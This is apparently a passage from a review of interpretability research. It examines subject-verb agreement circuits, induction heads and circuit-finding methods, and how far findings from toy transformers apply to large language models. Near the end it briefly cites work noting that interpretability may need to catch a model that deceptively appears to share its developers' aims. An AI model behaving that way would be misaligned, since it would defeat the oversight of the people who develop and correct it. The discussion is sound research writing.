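Counting neurons only at the subject could be misleading, because the estimated influence of neurons at the preposition and before the verb grew during training. But Pythia-1b's circuit as a whole did become more concentrated. Yao and colleagues measured how much necessity the 1,024 top-ranked neurons across all positions added to that of the heads alone. The top 16 neurons provided 12 per cent of this gain at step 2,000 and 52 per cent by the end of training.

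The leading head also changed, from one in layer 15 to one in layer 13. To find out which head carried a neuron's signal, Yao and colleagues altered the neuron, then altered it again while blocking its route through one head. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have travelled through that head. Some neurons stayed important throughout training, but their signals moved from the old head to the new one.

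The set of the three most important heads changed between step 2,000 and the end of training in all ten Pythia-410m runs, and the most important head changed in six of them. In the finished models, the most important head's score ranged from 32 to 88 per cent, so some models rely on one head much more than others. These heads were in layers 16 to 23. Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, so they can't be compared between seeds.

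Yao and colleagues don't know why this happens. They suggest that the model first uses whatever features are useful, forming a diffuse circuit that then helps a more specialised one develop.

### Eighteen neurons and one head

For the finished Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues built a small circuit partly by hand. They began with 21 promising neurons and removed the three that mattered least. The remaining 18 work with head 7 in layer 13:

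- **Ten neurons at the subject**, in layers 1 to 12, respond strongly to plural nouns. Their activity for singular nouns is about as low as for words that aren't nouns, so in these neurons "singular" is the absence of a plural signal, unlike the $-1$ of the hand-built model.
- **The head** carries the number to the last position before the verb.
- **Eight neurons at that position**, in layers 14 and 15, affect the choice of verb. Three favour the right form and five oppose it.

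Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages reduced the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78 per cent. Swapping in the activations from the other sentence changed it to $-2.29$, a sufficiency of 83 per cent. The original odds were 32 to 1 for the right verb. Without the circuit they fell to about 2 to 1, so the model still preferred the right verb, and after the swap they were about 10 to 1 for the wrong verb.

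Intervening on the head and all of the roughly 115,000 MLP neurons in these layers and positions gave only slightly higher scores, 83 and 88 per cent. Changing all those neurons except the 18 had almost no effect on agreement, even when the replacement activations came from sentences whose subject had the opposite number. This comparison leaves out the first MLP at the subject, because removing it damages the model's predictions in general. Yao and colleagues suggest that this MLP may be what first detects that a noun is plural. If so, the 18 neurons pass on and use the grammatical number computed earlier in the model.

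The head's part of the work takes place almost entirely along one direction. Yao and colleagues used distributed alignment search, the training method at issue in the dispute between Makelov and Wu, to find it:

| Part of the head's output | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 dimensions | 67% | 68% |
| The one trained direction | 70.9% | 71.5% |
| The other 255 dimensions | −4.5% | −3.3% |

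The trained direction has a slightly larger effect than the whole vector, which can be a sign of an artifact. But the other 255 dimensions have a negative effect about as large as the difference, so the two effects nearly add up to that of the whole vector. The whole vector also has a large effect by itself.

Yao and colleagues say that this circuit is not the complete agreement mechanism. Head 2 in layer 15 and neurons at the preposition also carry some of the signal. By the end of training, the main head reads the subject's number from both the subject and the preposition, though the link from the preposition has about half the effect of the link from the subject. In "the keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1b thus stores the number of "keys" at "to" and uses it later, although predicting the word after "to" doesn't require it. They also acknowledge that building the circuit involved several judgement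 calls and that a smaller or better one may exist.

### Where the circuit transfers and where it fails

Yao and colleagues found the circuit with one template and then tested it, unchanged, on other sentences:

| Test | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
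| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| No attractor | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |
| Phrase before the subject | At the office, the guard near the doctors | Not reported | 85% |
| Added adverb | The guard near the doctors often | Not reported | 42% |

The Wikipedia test used 80 sentences, and Yao and colleagues wrote the opposite-number version of each one themselves. The circuit also worked with 13 new subject nouns (82 per cent sufficiency) and 36 new pairs of verb forms (85 per cent).

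Most of these sentences start with their subject, so a model could choose the right verb by agreeing with the first noun. Putting a phrase before the subject tests for this shortcut. A model that used it would give the same verb after "At the office, the guard near the doctors" and "At the office, the guards near the doctors", because the first noun in both is "office". Pythia-1b prefers different verbs, and swapping the circuit's activations largely reverses its choice. The shortcut, which the toy agreement pilot could not rule out, is therefore a poor explanation for this model.

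With an adverb such as "often" before the verb, Pythia-1b is as confident as before, but swapping the circuit's activations no longer reverses its preference. Yao and colleagues suspect that the eight neurons near the output only work for predictions directly after a noun phrase. They propose testing whether the rest of the circuit is still active after the adverb and passes the subject's number to different neurons. Their account of how Pythia-1b chooses a verb is good for verbs right after a noun phrase and weaker for other positions.

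### Other kinds of agreement, other languages and new nouns

English also has agreement between determiners and nouns ("these keys") and between pronouns such as "themselves" and the words they refer to. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) asked whether models handle these types of agreement with the same components. They studied seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. In each model, for each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they selected the 1 per cent of residual-stream units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

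Different types of agreement shared 15 to 23 per cent of their selected units on average, while agreement and other phenomena shared 6 to 8 per cent. Random selections would share about 1 per cent. However, agreement shared 13 per cent with a control in which the paired sentences differed in a noun or verb but were both grammatical. Part of the overlap may therefore come from units that respond to a change of word.

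Switching off the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop varied widely between models, from 0.8 points for the DeepSeek model to 20.9 for the Gemma model. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their analyses as primarily correlational. They also measured activity at the end of a sentence that already contains the right or wrong verb, so a selected unit may detect errors without helping to choose the verb.

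Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison than the earlier one between English and Spanish in Gemma. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, they patched individual attention heads in models from five families and compared the important heads across 29 languages. Within a given model, the important heads were similar across languages whose verbs change with the subject. The heads for languages whose verbs don't change were less similar to these. English verbs mostly change only in the third-person singular ("she speaks"), and in exactly those cases the heads for English were closer to those of the first group. This suggests that the models use the same heads for languages that share a grammatical operation, not simply for languages that are related.

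To control the inputs, Gidi and colleagues used prompts that name the task, ask for the conjugation of a given verb and end with a pronoun such as "she". The subject comes right before the verb form, with no attractor between them. They warn that natural sentences may involve different heads, and they did not study MLPs, which contain most of the Pythia-1b circuit's components.

A model could also handle agreement by relying on the words it has often seen next to each noun. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (Studdiford and Misra, 2026) tested this with two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL 2B and 4B. The study added two new nouns, one for a single imaginary animal and the other for several, and trained only the embeddings of these nouns. In one condition, the captions were identical apart from the new noun, so only the pictures showed whether it was singular or plural.

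The models then chose the right verb for the new nouns more often than chance with zero to three attractors, though less often than for real nouns. Accuracy fell as the number of attractors rose. In the 2B model, the new embeddings had moved towards those of real nouns with the same grammatical number. Before adding the nouns, Studdiford and Misra had also used four methods to locate the number code. Interventions based on these methods worked on the new nouns too, with no significant difference between nouns learned from pictures and nouns learned from text.

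Since only the new embeddings could change, the model could handle the new nouns correctly only through its existing agreement mechanism. The result shows that this mechanism works for any noun whose embedding encodes number in the right form, even if the noun has never appeared with a verb that reveals its number. It doesn't show how the model originally learned agreement.

### Toy and pretrained models compared

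The best causal evidence for a toy transformer trained on agreement comes from the pilot by Sharma and colleagues, in which a single attention link was decisive in three of four runs. Set beside the pretrained models, it looks like this:

| Point of comparison | Toy agreement pilot | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that move the number | One in three runs, two in the fourth | One leading head and a few weaker ones in Gemma 2B and Pythia-1b |
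| Code for the number | Readable by a linear probe | One direction in the main heads of Gemma 2B and Pythia-1b, up to eight directions in BERT |
| Parallel routes | Through both layers in one run | Through a second head and the preposition in Pythia-1b |
| Redundant cues | None in the sentences | Spread the number over several positions in BERT |
| Components that oppose agreement | None reported | One head in Gemma 2B, five neurons in Pythia-1b |
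| Change during training | Not reported | New leading heads while accuracy stays high in Pythia |

The first two rows are the main similarities, but the toy models' small size largely forces them. With two layers and one head in each, at most two heads can move information between tokens. Pythia-1b has 128 heads, so finding that one of them does most of the moving is much more informative. A simple code for number is also unsurprising near the output, where any model compares two verb forms along a single direction. The stronger evidence is that the direction found in English also changes Spanish verbs in Gemma, and that a code located with real nouns also works for new ones in Qwen.

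The toy model and Pythia-1b both carry the subject's number along parallel routes. In the toy run, both routes were direct links from the subject to the verb. Pythia-1b can also get the number from the preposition, so cutting every direct link from the subject to the last position would not remove that information.

The toy model has no redundant cues to use because its sentences contain none, not because it is small. An experimenter could add sentences such as "the keys that fit the cabinet are", where "fit" also shows that the subject is plural. If the toy model then learned to use both words, cutting the link to the subject would no longer reduce its accuracy to chance.

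The five neurons that oppose agreement in Pythia-1b may keep the model from being too confident, although removing them all increases the agreement gap by about 25 per cent. Natural text contains agreement errors and unclear cases, and training penalises a model heavily for giving almost no probability to a word that then occurs. A toy language where the verb always agrees provides no such reason to limit confidence. Yao and colleagues did not test this explanation. A simple test would be to add a small share of wrong verbs to a toy model's training data and see whether opposing components appear.

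The last row of the table shows that the findings of an analysis can depend on when in training the model is examined. At step 2,000, Pythia-1b already chose the right verb in 99 per cent of pairs, and two heads in layer 15 were the main route for the signal. In the finished model, one of those heads has almost no effect, and most of the signal passes through a head in layer 13 that barely contributed at step 2,000.

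## What can and cannot be carried over to large language models

In both Pythia-1b and the toy agreement models, attention heads move information about the subject's number to the verb. Researchers learned this about Pythia-1b by examining it directly, rather than inferring it from a toy model. People draw at least five kinds of conclusions about large models from toy ones. Some need much more support than others, so how much a toy result alone can show depends on the conclusion.

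| Conclusion | Example | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| A transformer can do it | Two layers are enough to find a subject that follows a prepositional phrase | The large model's architecture can reproduce the toy's computation |
| The method can mislead | A probe reads number from an untrained network | The cause of the error is also present in the large model |
| This is a mechanism to look for | A head that ignores nouns after a preposition | Some test on the large model could show that the mechanism is absent |
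| The method is wrong this often | A search for circuits misses one head in five | The toy cases are a fair sample of the cases in which people will use the method |
| Large models do it this way | GPT-2 marks nouns that follow a preposition | The large model's data, training and size lead to the same solution |

A large model can usually reproduce a small one's computation, because its extra layers can add nothing to the residual stream. One exception is the hand-built head that attends to position 2. It reads the position from the residual stream, but Pythia's rotary position embeddings don't put it there. They only make the attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens. Even if a large model could use a solution, training may not find it.

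A single toy model can refute a general claim about a method. For example, if a probe can recover the subject's number from an untrained network, a successful probe doesn't always reveal something the model learned. But to predict that the same probe will mislead us in GPT-2, we also need to know that whatever made it succeed in the untrained network is present in GPT-2.

Using a small model to suggest a mechanism to look for in a large one requires the least similarity between the two, since the evidence will come from the large model. If the large model doesn't use that mechanism, a good search won't find it, and the researcher will have lost only some time.

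A method that works well on toy models can become much less reliable on a larger model, even if its error rates stay the same, because a smaller share of the heads may matter. Suppose a method finds 80 per cent of the heads that matter and wrongly selects 5 per cent of those that don't. In a toy model with eight heads, two of which matter, it selects 1.6 relevant heads and 0.3 irrelevant ones on average, so 84 per cent of its selections are right. If five of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small matter, it selects 4 relevant heads and about 7 irrelevant ones on average, so only 37 per cent of its selections are right. Assuming that the error rates stay the same is also optimistic.

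### The premises behind "large models do it this way"

The last conclusion in the table is the one people most want, and it needs a longer argument. Written out, it goes like this:

1. The toy model uses mechanism M.
2. Other training runs on the same kind of data also end in M.
3. The large model's training text has the regularities that made M useful, and no additional cues that make another solution easier.
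4. The large model's training favours M as much as the toy's did, even though the same weights must also serve many other tasks.
5. Extra layers and heads don't lead the large model to a different solution.
6. Therefore, the large model uses M.

Experiments on toy models can support the first two premises. The next three are about similarity of data, training pressure and scale, and most of the argument's weight rests on them. Let $t$ be the probability that the description of the toy model is right, and $q$ the probability that the large model is similar enough for the mechanism to carry over. Let $b$ be the probability that a dissimilar model uses M anyway. If a similar model uses M only when the description is right, then

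$$P(\text{the large model uses M}) = qt + (1-q)\,b .$$

With $q = 0.5$, $t = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, the result is 0.55. Excellent further work on the toy model might raise $t$ to 0.99, but the result would only rise to 0.595. Evidence of similarity that raised $q$ to 0.8 would bring it to 0.76. (The numbers are invented, but the imbalance is typical whenever similarity is the weaker link.)

BERT encodes number differently when a sentence contains redundant cues, as English sentences often do. For agreement, this is direct evidence against the premise about data.

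Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2018), in *Understanding (with) Toy Models*, argue that a toy model within a well-confirmed theory can help us understand how something actually happens, while one that stands alone may only show how it could happen. A model of the solar system with a single planet can explain a real orbit because Newton's theory lets us calculate how little the other planets affect it. Nobody has a comparable theory of which circuits training will produce, so a toy transformer's circuit mostly shows how a large language model could handle agreement.

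Psychologists had a similar debate about neural networks as models of the mind. In *Networks and Theories*, McCloskey (1991) argued that a network that performs a task is not by itself a theory of how people perform it. He suggested using networks somewhat as biologists use animal models, as simpler systems to study while developing a theory. Even if we knew exactly how such a network works, we might not know whether people do the task the same way. Interpretability researchers are in a better position than psychologists because they can inspect the large language model itself and intervene on any part of it.

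### Induction heads

The best-known attempt to carry a mechanism from toy models to large ones concerns induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 in two-layer models without MLPs. In the text "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the vector at "sat" records that "cat" came before. At the second "cat", a head in the second layer uses that record to attend to "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. The same heads also continued repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English could not help.

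Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*) looked for induction heads in 34 transformers of different sizes. They proposed that these heads, including versions that match similar rather than identical tokens, might account for most in-context learning. By in-context learning they meant that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, which they measured by comparing the model's prediction error at the 500th token with that at the 50th.

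"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens, because the weights of larger models could not be traced as precisely as those of two-layer models. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and make that token more likely to be predicted next. A head in a large model can pass this test without working the way the two-layer heads did.

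Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads explain most in-context learning by model size. They considered it strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but only medium and correlational for large models. One of their six arguments was that many measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones, so the simplest explanation is that the mechanism stays the same. This argument supports the similarity premises, but they called their overall case circumstantial.

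Later work showed which findings carried over to large language models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured few-shot learning, in which the model sees ten examples of a task and must then solve a new case. The output of a function vector head encodes which task the examples demonstrate.

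Induction heads and function vector heads hardly overlap, but heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while keeping the strongest function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this lowered few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the strongest induction heads lowered it much more, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, both groups mattered about equally.

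On the 2022 measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank with scale. So part of the disagreement came from two different meanings of "in-context learning". Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads started training as induction heads, and never the reverse. They speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

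Induction heads remain important when the task resembles the one on which they were discovered. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on learning to predict synthetic token sequences from the context. Switching off all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect in any of the models.

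*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examined. But switching off the MLP in the same layer hurt performance on a copying task about as much as switching off the strongest head, or more. In Pythia-70m, the loss was 2.16 for the MLP and 1.41 for the head. Removing an entire MLP may damage much else, so this doesn't show that the MLP takes part in the copying, but the question could not have come up in models without MLPs.

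Data also affect whether and when the mechanism appears. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a longer context delays induction heads. It also cites earlier evidence that in-context learning depends on properties of natural language such as burstiness, the tendency of words to occur in clusters.

Researchers have found induction heads in many models. But the broader claim that large models learn from their context mainly through induction heads fails for few-shot learning, because the finding from small models does not hold in large ones.

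### Two heads, or a longer circuit

Indirect object identification is the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the correct name, here "Mary". *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* trained a one-layer model on a symbolic version of the task, with six names and a fixed length of six tokens. With one head, the model gave each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about 0.5, but with two heads it always predicted the correct name.

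The two heads divide the work in a simple way. If $c$ and $w$ are the directions for the correct and the wrong name, one head adds roughly $c + w$ and the other roughly $c - w$. Their sum is

$$(c + w) + (c - w) = 2c ,$$

so the wrong name cancels out. The match is only approximate, since the second head's output also has a component along $c + w$.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues reported a much larger circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, in which several classes of heads pass information along in successive steps. The toy-model paper suggests that circuits in broadly trained models may be "overly complex due to multi-task pressures", and that training on a single task can reveal simpler ones.

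That may be true, but the comparison doesn't show it, because the two models have different tasks. The toy model's names always occupy the same three positions, and one of its heads attends to positions regardless of which names they contain. Without position information, the same architecture reached only about 70 per cent. GPT-2 has to handle names anywhere in sentences of any form, so its additional heads may be necessary. The toy model was also trained on all 60 possible sequences, so none are left to test whether it learned a general rule.

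The paper acknowledges that it doesn't explore how varied the sentences must become before two heads are no longer enough. Testing this would help distinguish between the explanations. If the circuit grows as the templates become more varied, at least part of GPT-2's complexity comes from the task. If it grows only when the model must also learn unrelated tasks, that supports the multi-task pressure explanation. The result shows that a transformer can solve the fixed version with two heads, but we can't yet infer that GPT-2's circuit is larger than it needs to be.

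### Do failures carry over better than successes?

A common view is that a method that fails on a toy model will probably fail on large models too, but that success on a toy model doesn't show the method will work on large ones. The reasoning is that toy models are the easy case, so a method that can't find the mechanism among eight heads is unlikely to find it among thousands.

A toy model can be easy in most respects but unusually hard for a particular method. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* notes in its limitations that both its bracket task and its agreement task depend on retrieving a single matching token, which may favour narrowly focused attention over computation spread across the model. A task that combines several variables could show a smaller gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. If so, the poor performance of probes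 on bracket strings partly reflects the choice of task.

Interpretability researchers often simplify a model before describing it, for example by keeping only the few directions along which its internal vectors vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the simplified model behaves like the original on unfamiliar input, in both a toy task and a more realistic one.

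In one study, researchers trained two-layer transformers on bracket strings with up to ten levels of nesting, then reduced the keys and queries of the second layer's head to a few dimensions. With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often differed from it. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

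Friedman and colleagues also simplified the head by making it put all its attention on the highest-scoring token. This version matched the original on familiar and new arrangements but was less faithful on deeper nesting, where it scored slightly higher than the original's score of about 75 per cent.

Simplifying in this way is risky because a direction with little variance can still matter. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) illustrates this with a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the experimenters kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four directions.

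Friedman and colleagues then trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java code. Models with simplified attention heads again matched the originals less well on unfamiliar programming languages than on Java. The gap was largest for one head that seems to be an induction head. Simplifying it reduced agreement with the original model on repeated words to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the new languages.

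But the gap from the bracket task did not reappear when they tested Java functions with deeper nesting, so only the general warning about simplified models carried over. They suggest that in code written by people, other parts of the context also help predict the type of bracket, so simplifying one attention head matters less.

If an interpretability method succeeds or fails on a small transformer, we can expect the same result on a large language model only when the reason for that result also applies there.

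### From arithmetic to agreement in GPT-2

Researchers validated circuit probing on toy models and then applied it to agreement. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) start with a variable that the model might compute, such as the subject's number, and search one attention or MLP block for a small set of neurons whose output separates sentences by that variable. The search can switch neurons off but can't change their weights, so it is less able than an ordinary probe to build something the model doesn't compute.

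They then run two tests. In the first, they store one output vector for each value of the variable and check whether each new output is closest to the vector for the correct value. In the second, they switch off the selected neurons to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

One toy model had to compute $a^2 - b^2$ modulo 113, which equals $(a+b)(a-b)$. Circuit probing found the two squares rather than the sum and difference, as did most of the other methods tested. Another model had to compute $a^2 + b$, so $b^2$ was irrelevant. An ordinary linear probe still read $b^2$ with 100 per cent accuracy, while circuit probing scored 54.9 per cent, close to chance (50 per cent).

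Switching off the neurons that the search had selected for the irrelevant variable, $b^2$, destroyed the model's performance, although they did not compute $b^2$. A large effect in the second test is therefore weak evidence that neurons compute a variable unless they have also passed the first test.

Another method failed on this task, possibly for a reason specific to toy models. Removing all linearly readable information about $a^2$ ruined accuracy from the start of training, before the model had learned to compute $a^2$. With only 113 input symbols, a linear probe can read $a^2$ from the identity of $a$, so removing that information destroys the input. A probe can likewise fit any labels to 80 noun forms. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is too large for this, but the problem returns if GPT-2 is tested on a template with 80 nouns.

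In GPT-2 Small, Lepori and colleagues looked for the subject's number at the last token before the verb, in sentences with one attractor. They found a circuit in the attention block of layer 6. Switching it off made the model substantially worse at choosing between "is" and "are", including in sentences with two attractors. Switching off equally large random sets of neurons did not. The arithmetic results were a reason to try the method, but this is good evidence mainly because of the controls in GPT-2 itself.

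Lepori and colleagues could not identify a circuit for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Medium using circuit probing. To interpret that result, we would need to know how often the method misses a circuit that exists, and we can't learn this from toy models trained on a few arithmetic tasks. The method searches one block at a time, which is a restriction in GPT-2 Medium, with its 24 layers, but not in a single-layer model. Lepori and colleagues also report that most attention layers in GPT-2 can compute the subject's number, so other layers may compensate when one circuit is turned off. They therefore warn that circuit probing can't yet show that a real-world system does not perform a computation.

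### A language model with known neurons

Between toy tasks and ordinary language models, there is now an intermediate option. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on natural-looking text but designed it to be easier to interpret. The text is TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. The model has five layers with eight heads each and vectors of 256 numbers. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and at each token only the eight most active contribute to the output. If $S$ is the set of those eight, $a_i$ the activity of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ its fixed output vector, the MLP adds

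$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i .$$

Because so few neurons can be active at once, each has to specialise. To measure this, Korznikov and colleagues had another language model describe 100 random neurons from the texts that activated them most. It then used each description to judge whether the neuron would be active in new texts. These are the shares it got right:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 |
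| Ordinary model that predicts text equally well | 0.605 |
| Ordinary model with equally many neurons | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 0.866 |

Small sets of neurons were also enough to account for single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. With only 11 neurons left on, it kept 95 per cent of that probability, and with only those 11 switched off it kept 20 per cent. In 15 further examples the median circuit had 12 neurons, though in one example 50 neurons were not enough to reach 95 per cent.

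Korznikov and colleagues say that these neurons provide an "operational ground truth" in two senses: we know exactly which vectors the MLP adds up, and people can understand what the neurons respond to.

The structural sense is exact, but it applies to every MLP, because an MLP's output is always a sum over its neurons. The design limits that sum to at most eight terms. The claim about meaning rests on a measured score of 0.866, which leaves room for neurons with unclear or mixed roles. The known units are also limited to the MLPs, while the crucial step for agreement, moving the subject's number between positions, happens in ordinary attention layers. Nor does anyone know the true circuit for a prediction in advance. The researchers found the 11 neurons by the same kind of search they would use in any other model, so they can't use the Sparse Transformer to check whether that search found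 the right circuit.

Researchers can use a small transformer to test methods for recovering a layer's underlying vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct a layer's output as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. A transcoder learns a similar sum but predicts the output from the layer's input. Korznikov and colleagues compared each true vector $v_i$ with the closest vector each method learned. The average similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder, where 1 is a perfect match.

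There is more reason to expect the autoencoder's failure to carry over than most of the other results. Autoencoders assume that the output is a sparse sum of fixed vectors, and this is exactly true in this model, so the method had its best chance. The transcoder's success is less informative about ordinary models because its structure is very similar to that of the MLP it imitates. It still did better than the autoencoder when the researchers changed how its sparsity worked, but nobody knows whether the vectors that matter in an ordinary MLP form such a sparse sum.

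Limited similarity to large language models is also still a problem. When Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, each of its neurons typically combined about 150 neurons from the sparse layer. All their models share one random seed. The researchers also acknowledge that five-layer models trained on children's stories don't cover abstract reasoning or world knowledge.

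### The case for and against toy models

Researchers who favour toy models mostly argue that simple cases are the best place to form ideas. Elhage and colleagues hoped to find patterns in small models that they could then look for in larger ones, though they acknowledged that they were very far from fully understanding the larger models. Induction heads are one such pattern, found first in small models and then in larger ones. Toy models also let researchers catch methodological errors that they would miss if they didn't know the right answer. For example, a linear probe found $b^2$ in a model whose task did not require it.

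Critics doubt that the results carry over to large models. Korznikov and colleagues object that toy models with hand-made tasks don't process natural language, so it is unclear what we can learn from them about real models. Yin and Steinhardt see their results as evidence against strong versions of universality, the idea that different networks learn the same mechanisms. Friedman and colleagues draw a parallel with early research on the retina, which used simple bars and grids. Experiments with these patterns could not have revealed what some retinal neurons do, because those neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

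Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that much interpretability research aims to make AI systems safer. They consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures, such as a model that deceptively appears to share its developers' aims. Researchers cannot study failures of this kind in a model that only chooses between "is" and "are".

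These objections are strong against the claim that large models work like toy ones. They matter much less when a toy model serves as a counterexample, because a method's wrong answer about a fully known mechanism is an error whether or not large models work the same way. The objections also suggest a way to make toy models more informative. An experimenter could start with the agreement templates and add the missing conditions one at a time, first a second word that shows the subject's number, then adverbs before the verb, then an unrelated task for the same weights. If the mechanism survives each addition, there is some reason to expect it in a model trained on real text. If it changes, the experimenter learns which condition caused the change.
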